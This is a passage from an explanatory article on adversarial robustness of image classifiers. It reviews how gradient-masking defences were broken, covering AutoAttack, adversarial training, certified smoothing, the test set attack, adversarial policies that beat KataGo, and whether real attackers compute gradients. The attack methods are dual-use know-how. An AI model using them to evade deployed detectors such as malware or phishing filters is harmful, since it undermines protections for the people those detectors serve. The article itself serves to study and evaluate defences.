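Some of the seven put a step with no useful gradient in front of the network. Suppose the toy model rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the photograph. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero. The attacker keeps the rounding on the forward pass but ignores it on the backward pass. This gives the same gradient as before, (−1.16, 0.06, 0.91, −0.67), and a change of 0.2 per pixel survives the rounding and produces the label "gibbon". Athalye and colleagues call the technique backward pass differentiable approximation.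 It needs only a smooth function that roughly imitates the step.

Other defences randomly changed the image or the network on each run, so a gradient computed on one run was unreliable for the next. Expectation over transformation, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle, solves this by averaging gradients over many runs.

| Defence | Images | Why gradient attacks failed | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
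|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | ImageNet | Rebuilds the image with steps that have no slope | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Passes the image through a very long computation | 46% | 9% |

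The paper that proposed random resizing considered an attack that averaged over many random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the model less accurate under attack than adversarial training alone, which gave 47% accuracy at the same budget. The combined version had trained against a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

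The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the nearest one an image generator can produce. The attack worked on 45% of digits. The two defences that didn't rely on masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce either one's accuracy below the claimed level.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

After 2018 most researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had passed such tests. They lowered the accuracy of all thirteen below what the original papers claimed, using only well-known techniques.

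One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, is designed to hide the gradient. Each layer keeps its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values survive, so the loss is broken into many small pieces, and the slope on one piece can't be used to predict the next. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. The attack required about two million gradients per image, but it cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

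Another defence was a detector that added noise to each input and looked for unusually large shifts in the logits. It caught PGD's examples because the network is abnormally confident about them, and minimum-change examples because they lie abnormally close to a boundary. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both traits by picking an ordinary picture from another class and altering the input until its logits matched that picture's. The simplest version of the detector, which had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, caught 17% of these examples. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the same detector caught none, although it still raised false alarms on ordinary images.

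One defence passed its logits through an exponential and then a logarithm, which changes nothing mathematically but makes the gradients numerically unstable. Another was so random that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the model got it wrong.

The original tests often failed because their designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

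### What AutoAttack does

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an attempt to automate as much of this testing as possible. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so a defender can't weaken the test by choosing a bad step size. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

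**Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** runs for 100 steps and starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. It checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

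In the two-pixel example, PGD with steps of 0.1 eventually alternated between (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.7), on either side of the peak. Only half of those steps raise the loss, so Auto-PGD's rule would halve the step to 0.05 and restart from (0.8, 0.6). Ignoring momentum, the next step would land exactly on the peak.

**Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss** deals with oversized logits. The loss is

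$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the toy photograph it is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. With the logits multiplied by 100, it is −100/200, which is still −0.5. The factor cancels, and so does any constant added to every logit, so the gradient is the same for both versions of the model. After the hand-made attack the logits are 1.1, 1.7 and 0.1, and the loss is 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38. A positive value always means that the label is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.

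Like DeepFool, **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, and it succeeds if that change is within the budget. It also tries nine target labels, each time treating the boundary between that label and the correct one as flat.

**Square Attack** gets 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradient at all, so it can catch models that only hide theirs.

In Croce and Hein's tests, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 models with L∞ budgets, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Auto-PGD lowered that to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the new loss.

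The next table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each of the four attacks, with budgets of about 8/255.

| Network | No attack | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Network with very large logits | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
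| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same results, and Square Attack does worse, as expected, because it has less information without gradients. On the second network, the cross-entropy attack barely works because almost every entry of its gradient is zero. On the third, Square Attack does better than all three gradient attacks, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

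Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it found a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. A modified version that averages over the randomness also found a lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences.

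### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the k-winners-take-all defence shows why further attacks may be needed. The defence's claimed accuracy under attack was 52.4%. Accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack, but only 0.16% when Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with the same defence. Someone who used only AutoAttack would have greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

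Gradient masking can also be much harder to spot. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with an extra smooth network in front, which has no step that should obviously break the gradient. They still resisted PGD and AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including FAB. Square Attack could break a single classifier of this kind, but not a defence that switched at random among several. AutoAttack's version for randomised models contains only gradient attacks, so it can miss the masking.

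RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and it aims to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. It especially encourages these submissions when AutoAttack flags that it may have overestimated a model's robustness.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has survived these tests better than any other practical defence. The defender attacks each batch of training images with PGD, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images with their correct labels. This is an approximate way to solve the min-max problem from the section on PGD.

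By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true worst perturbation, a step against the gradient at that perturbation also reduces the worst-case loss. This holds even though changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network under PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

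Adversarial training requires a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to recognise FGSM's narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify unmodified images. Adversarial training is also slow. The CIFAR-10 training used seven PGD steps per image, so each update took about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

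In 2017, the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried left their models with 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack later left their public models with 88.5% and 44.0%. Three years of stronger attacks had lowered the figures by less than two percentage points, while the accuracy of many rival defences had dropped to almost nothing. This is good evidence that the robustness was real, though it doesn't prove that the figures are exact.

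### The best models in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. These were the leaders in July 2026:

| Images and budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
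| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by more than 30 percentage points since 2017, but the best model still fails on a quarter of the images under attack. Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. The ImageNet figure looks better partly because the perturbation budget is half as large.

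Progress may also have slowed, since the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, ranks a different CIFAR-10 model first. That model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has the same WideResNet-94-16 architecture as the leader in the table. MeanSparse modifies networks that have already been trained, so the two rankings may differ only in whether they include the modified version.

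The MeanSparse figures should be read with some caution. The method replaces small deviations of a feature from its average with the average itself, and this flattening could also mask gradients. *MeanSparse* (2024) tests for this with an adaptive attack that penalises changes the flattening would erase. The attack was stronger than ordinary PGD, but most of the benefit seems to have remained, since the paper still calls the improvement significant. However, the test used only a small ResNet-18 and 50 steps. The same people also designed both the defence and the attack, which is how the thirteen defences of 2020 passed their original tests. The 75.3% could well be right, but researchers have tried less hard to disprove it than the 2017 figures.

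Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Comparing a defended model with the best undefended one exaggerates the loss, because the best undefended models often have better architectures. Where Bunzel could match the architecture exactly, the defended models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Training against attacks bounded in one norm also gives only limited protection against attacks bounded in others.

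### What a certificate adds

A proof gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, which an attack cannot. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests was proven to classify at least 93.32% of the test digits correctly under any change within a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy is therefore between those two figures, which leaves only about 64 of the 10,000 test digits unresolved.

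Proofs like this are hard to get for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty by proving something about a different classifier. It takes an ordinary network, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, and returns the label that comes up most often. If the network gives the correct label to a share $p$ of all noisy copies, and $p$ is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

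$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.975) = 1.96$. Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019.

The formula is easiest to see for a flat boundary at distance $R$ from the image. Noise produces a wrong label only when it moves the image more than $R$ towards the boundary, so the share of correct labels is $p = \Phi(R/\sigma)$, and solving for $R$ gives the formula. The proof shows that no other boundary shape with the same $p$ lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change.

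Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25, and the network labels 9,000 out of 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph "panda". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 89%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.89)$ is 1.23, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.23, or about 0.31. No attack within that radius will work, including attacks not yet invented.

The guarantee, however, took 10,000 runs of the network for one photograph. The network must also classify noisy images, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean ones. Adding runs increases the radius only slowly. If all 10,000 noisy copies were classified as "panda", the radius would be 0.80, and 100,000 unanimous copies would raise it only to 0.95. More noise increases the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

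The radius is also small compared with the budgets in the rankings. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ change of $\varepsilon$ can have an L2 norm of up to 55$\varepsilon$. A radius of 0.31 therefore covers all L∞ changes only up to about 1.4/255, compared with the standard budget of 8/255. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius covers all L∞ changes only up to about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

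*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise reports that certified radii are typically smaller than the size of changes people can't see. It concludes that no current defence combines guarantees, practical robustness and scalability to the systems companies deploy.

### Checking a robustness claim

A reader can find many weak claims without running any code:

- **Is the claim complete?** It should give the norm, the budget, the accuracy and what the attacker knows. A limit on the attacker's computing time doesn't count as robustness, because a tenfold slower attack still works.
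- **Did anyone attack this particular defence?** AutoAttack is the minimum. An adaptive attack should come after the defence is final, cover all of its parts and preferably come from someone else.
- **Do weak attacks beat strong ones?** Athalye and colleagues list three such warning signs. One step works better than many, an attack without gradients works better than one with them, or random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none.
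- **Does accuracy keep falling as the budget grows?** It should reach 0% once the attacker can change the image completely. An L∞ budget of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, so that the model can only guess, yet Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy at 0.7.
- **Did the test rely on transfer?** Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so they can't refute a claim of 50% or less.
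- **How accurate would the same network be without the defence?** An accuracy of 84% on clean images could mean a loss of two points or ten.

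## Is an attacker a more serious threat than a natural change in the data?

A model in use meets inputs that differ from its training data whether or not anyone attacks it. Suppose a new camera or a foggy week changes the distribution of inputs from $P$ to $Q$. The model's average error is then

$$R_Q(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[f(x) \ne y\right]$$

An attacker with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ starts from ordinary inputs and makes the worst allowed change to each one. The average error is then

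$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne y\}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

The second quantity is a special case of the first. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compare several definitions of an attack, including one in which the attacker moves the whole distribution. They measure the move with the ∞-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$. Two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other if someone can turn one into the other without moving any input further than $\varepsilon$. If every input keeps its label, then under mild technical conditions

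$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \sup_{Q:\;W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} R_Q(f)$$

so the error under attack equals the highest error on any distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

*Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) proves this with two inequalities. If the attacker replaces every input with its worst version, the altered inputs form a distribution within $\varepsilon$ of $P$, so the right side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, every distribution on the right comes from moving inputs by at most $\varepsilon$, and no such move does more harm than the worst one, so the left side is at least as large as the right.

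The five images from the section on minimum-change attacks need changes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 to fool the model. In the worst nearby distribution within a budget of 0.5, the first two images cross the boundary, so the error is 40%. Random changes of the same size would probably leave all five labels correct. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) likewise writes the error under attack as ordinary error on a shifted distribution. That distribution depends on the classifier, so an attack is a distribution shift chosen against one particular model.

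No natural shift within the attacker's distance limit can do more harm than the best attack, but natural shifts can exceed that limit. Fog can change most pixels by far more than 8/255, so we can't tell from the theorem whether fog or an attacker is worse for a real car.

The choice of distance measure also matters. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) shows that limiting the average distance instead of the largest one gives a stricter test. With an average limit of 0.5, an attacker could move the five images a total distance of 2.5, which is enough to push four of them over the boundary. Other measures limit how much of the probability moves but not how far. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that for some of these, the worst case moves all of that probability to the single input with the highest loss. A real attacker can do much the same by sending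 one bad input repeatedly.

### Searching for rare failures

Failures can be easy for an attacker to find even when a model's error rate is low. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a synthetic dataset on which a network's test error was below one in 100 million. Someone testing random inputs would need more than 100 million of them, on average, to see one mistake, but an attacker could find mistakes reliably.

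An attacker can find inputs that cause mistakes within the training distribution. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes of artificial points. The networks were over 99% accurate on random test points, yet a search that used no gradients found a mistake near every point they had classified correctly. Much larger training sets helped, but going from 20 dimensions to 100 required almost 100 times as many points. With 500 dimensions, ten million points weren't enough.

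Madan and colleagues also rendered pictures of 3D objects from random camera positions. In over 71% of cases, their search turned a correct answer into a wrong one by changing the camera's position, by an average of only 1.83%. This is weaker evidence about rare failures, because the networks got only 58% to 82% of random views right. A camera angle that causes an error can also occur by chance, but an attacker can find it deliberately and reuse it.

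### One mistake, sent a thousand times

Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% on ordinary data and makes 1,000 independent decisions. We would expect about 10 mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 3, so more than 20 would be very unusual. But an attacker who knows one input on which the model fails can send it 1,000 times and cause 1,000 mistakes. The error rate on ordinary data is still 1%, but it no longer predicts how often the model fails on the inputs it receives.

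Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works out what happens when the attacker has to find the failing input first. The attacker sends ordinary test images until the model gets one wrong, then repeats that image, a method known as the test set attack. If the error rate is $r$, the search takes $1/r$ tries on average. Over $m$ inputs, the error rate under attack is about

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

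For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate and 10,000 inputs, the search takes about 50 tries, and the total error is about 99.5%. To keep the total error to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000.

This attack needs no gradient, surrogate or perturbation. Adversarial training usually makes it easier, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Based on the July 2026 figures from the previous section, finding a mistake would take about 200 tries against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which had an error rate of 0.5%, and about 16 against the leading defended model, which had an error rate of 6.4%.

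Making the model's answers random only partly helps. If the most likely answer to an input is wrong, the model still gets that input wrong at least half the time. Goodfellow argues for models that keep changing after deployment. The simplest version stores every input and rejects repeats, which stops the basic attack of sending the same failing input again. But an attacker can add a little noise to each copy, or collect thousands of different failing inputs in advance. The model would also reject an honest user's email if someone had already sent the same one.

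How many times an attacker can try depends on the consequences of failing. Someone testing patterned glasses at a guarded door risks arrest each time, but someone trying to get a fake photograph past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and needs only one to pass. With $k$ possible labels, forcing a particular one takes roughly $k$ times as many tries as causing any error, so the test set attack hardly works on speech recognition, where the output is a whole sentence.

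Natural errors aren't fully independent either, since fog affects every car on the same road at once. But the weather doesn't depend on which conditions the model handles worst.

### Do two models protect each other?

Engineers often guard against rare faults with redundancy. If two models each have a 1% error rate and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one input in 10,000. Even without an attacker, the real rate is usually higher, because similar models tend to fail on the same inputs.

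If an attacker sends only inputs that fool the first model, and half of them also fool the second, both models fail on half of the attacker's inputs, which is 5,000 times the independent rate. In the 2016 transfer experiment, images computed on four networks fooled a fifth network at least 94% of the time. An attacker who has copies of both models can also search for an input that fools both, and then use it repeatedly.

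Redundancy still gives some protection if the system raises an alarm whenever the models disagree, because the attacker then has to get the same wrong label from both. In the 2016 experiment, the unseen network gave the attacker's chosen label only 11% to 46% of the time. Such inputs therefore take longer to find, but once the attacker has one, they can reuse it without triggering the alarm.

### KataGo: superhuman and still beatable

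KataGo is the strongest open-source program for Go and plays far better than the best humans. Go is a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat KataGo. This adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but couldn't see the network's weights. During a game it could only make legal moves.

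The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. A rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took. The adversary found a cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

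The table shows how often adversaries beat different versions of KataGo. Visits are the positions KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was already much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

| Version under attack | Attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
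| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on the newer attacks too | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
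| Vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo with 32 visits (search steps) per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about 50% more computation, and it won 47% of games with a variation on the same strategy.

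*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the later defences in the table. The gift attack on the December 2023 version was new. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing, and the adversary learned to cause this mistake with only 6% of KataGo's computation. The version that went through nine rounds of attack and defence beat nearly every adversary it had trained against, but lost to new ones. One of these won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the defender's computation.

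The defences did make attacks require more computation. That last adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. Stopping a known attack also takes relatively little computation. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. A defender who ran many more rounds might run out of weaknesses to fix, but none of the versions tested up to May 2024 had reached that point.

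A deliberate search found two weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Go should be an easy case for robustness, since KataGo is superhuman, the attacker has few legal moves and the program trains by playing against an opponent.

Other Go programs also had this weakness. Without retraining, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and used it without computer help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in over 90% of games, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

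### Corruption and attack on the same models

Natural shift is harder to test, because nobody can list every change that might happen. Researchers often use a benchmark with 15 common corruptions, such as blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports results on this benchmark for two versions of the Inception v3 image classifier. The table shows their accuracy on ImageNet photographs, averaged over the five levels.

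| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Average of 11 corruptions, without Gaussian noise | 45.0% | 52.6% |

These corruptions are easy to see, and many are severe, but the ordinary model still classifies almost half of the images correctly. In Goyal and Chaudhari's 2026 tests on a different sample of ImageNet photographs, a gradient attack reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 2.5%.

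A network that is accurate on corrupted images may not be accurate under attack, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10 photographs with the most severe contrast change, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate. Under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network is still 44.0% accurate, while iterative attacks fool an ordinary network on almost every image. The best 2026 model's robust accuracy of 75.3% applies only to attacks within the budget, not to fog or contrast changes.

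A small accidental change can also be as damaging as an attack. Ford and colleagues tested the noise-trained Inception v3 on photographs with the strongest level of Gaussian noise, and it classified 57% correctly. On the benchmark's published copies, which its creators had saved as JPEG files, accuracy fell to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference between the two sets. The images were already very noisy, so this doesn't mean that saving a clean photograph as a JPEG is dangerous.

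### Are adversarial examples just ordinary errors nearby?

Ford and colleagues argue that we should expect adversarial examples, given how often models fail in noise. If the decision boundary is flat and the model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, the L2 distance to the nearest error is $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which is also the certified-radius formula from randomised smoothing. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, while the noise typically moves the image by 5.54.

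Real networks roughly follow this rule. Ford and colleagues found that 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph got the label "miniature poodle". At that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and they found one at 0.189 with a targeted attack. With an untargeted attack, they found a different wrong label at only 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how robust a model can be on images with Gaussian noise already added, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies, at least half of those copies must be within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. To keep the median distance to an error at 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.1, a model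 could misclassify at most about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. Any method that makes noisy images robust to attack must therefore almost eliminate ordinary errors in that noise.

Researchers can also check a defence easily by measuring its accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that relied on gradient masking, and none of them improved this accuracy. But failing the check doesn't prove that a defence is worthless, because an adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

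Adversarial examples can differ from the mistakes a model makes on clean test images. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared the two on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. The test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes and were hard for people too, while adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only changes that produced images the task could naturally contain cut the number of adversarial errors by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, which fits Ford and colleagues' account.

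The link to noise explains why attacks succeed, but it isn't a reason to worry about them less. Ford and colleagues themselves conclude that a model that still fails on corrupted images isn't secure.

### Do attackers need small perturbations?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the change had to be invisible, but they couldn't find one. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers draw their images from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with. If a driver gets a camera to misread a licence plate, a person will look at the photograph.

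The stop-sign attack, in which stickers on a sign fool a self-driving car, has drawn particular criticism. Computing the stickers takes skill, and they may not work on the car's own model. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background behind each digit, by as much as they liked, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Even drawing a line at random across the image fooled it after a median of six attempts.

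This is a strong argument against modeling real attackers as limited to small L∞ changes, but it doesn't mean attackers are harmless. Spammers, pirates and malware authors are real attackers, and removing that limit can only help them.

People now ask vision-language models about pictures, which may also change the search for a realistic case. If someone shares a photograph that looks normal to its viewers but makes a model describe something else, an obvious alteration would make the attack fail. But the alteration only has to look unsuspicious, which allows more changes than a strict perturbation budget does.

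Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees in their paper with the others' suggestion to judge security partly by the total volume of inputs that a model gets wrong. He argues that volume is usually irrelevant. For almost any photograph, FGSM leads to one specific point, and a set of such points can have no volume, yet an attacker can reach them easily and predictably. He thinks it matters more whether errors are easy to find, work on several models and can be repeated.

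### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tricks, and that companies have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

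A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a phishing detector in daily use. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries.

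The evidence is less conclusive than the paper's title. If an attack had made the phishing detector confident that a page was safe, the experts would never have seen that page. Incident reports also rarely describe how an attacker produced an input. In their 2023 conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Later work has mostly supported them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases. In some, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker would want, and in others, academics had tested a working system without malice. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on commercial cloud services work less well than research papers suggest. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial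 Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade intrusion detection systems, whose models attackers normally can't see or query.

An attacker doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best, much as Square Attack does with images. The contest winners showed that a few hundred informed guesses can also be enough. Defenders can use the finding that real attackers use simple methods to decide what to prepare for first, but they can learn little from it about how well a model would survive a more capable attacker.

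### How common do attacks have to be?

Part of the disagreement is over how much harm each attack does and how often attacks happen. Suppose a model makes a million decisions, and a change in the data raises its error rate from 2% to 5%. That causes 30,000 extra mistakes. If attackers send one input in a thousand and succeed 90% of the time, they cause 900 mistakes. The attacks do more total harm only if each of their mistakes is, on average, more than 33 times as harmful as one caused by the change in the data.

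These numbers are invented, and Gilmer, Ford, Apruzzese and their colleagues don't measure the totals for real systems. Natural shift plausibly does more harm overall, because it affects every deployed model and nobody needs a motive to cause it. But this depends on the application. For example, nearly all the inputs that matter to a spam filter come from people trying to get past it.

The same arithmetic shows when a defence is worth its loss of ordinary accuracy. Let $L$ be the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, $G$ the accuracy gained under attack, and $k$ the cost of a mistake under attack relative to an ordinary one. The defence pays off if attacks make up more than this share of inputs:

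$$a = \frac{L}{L + kG}$$

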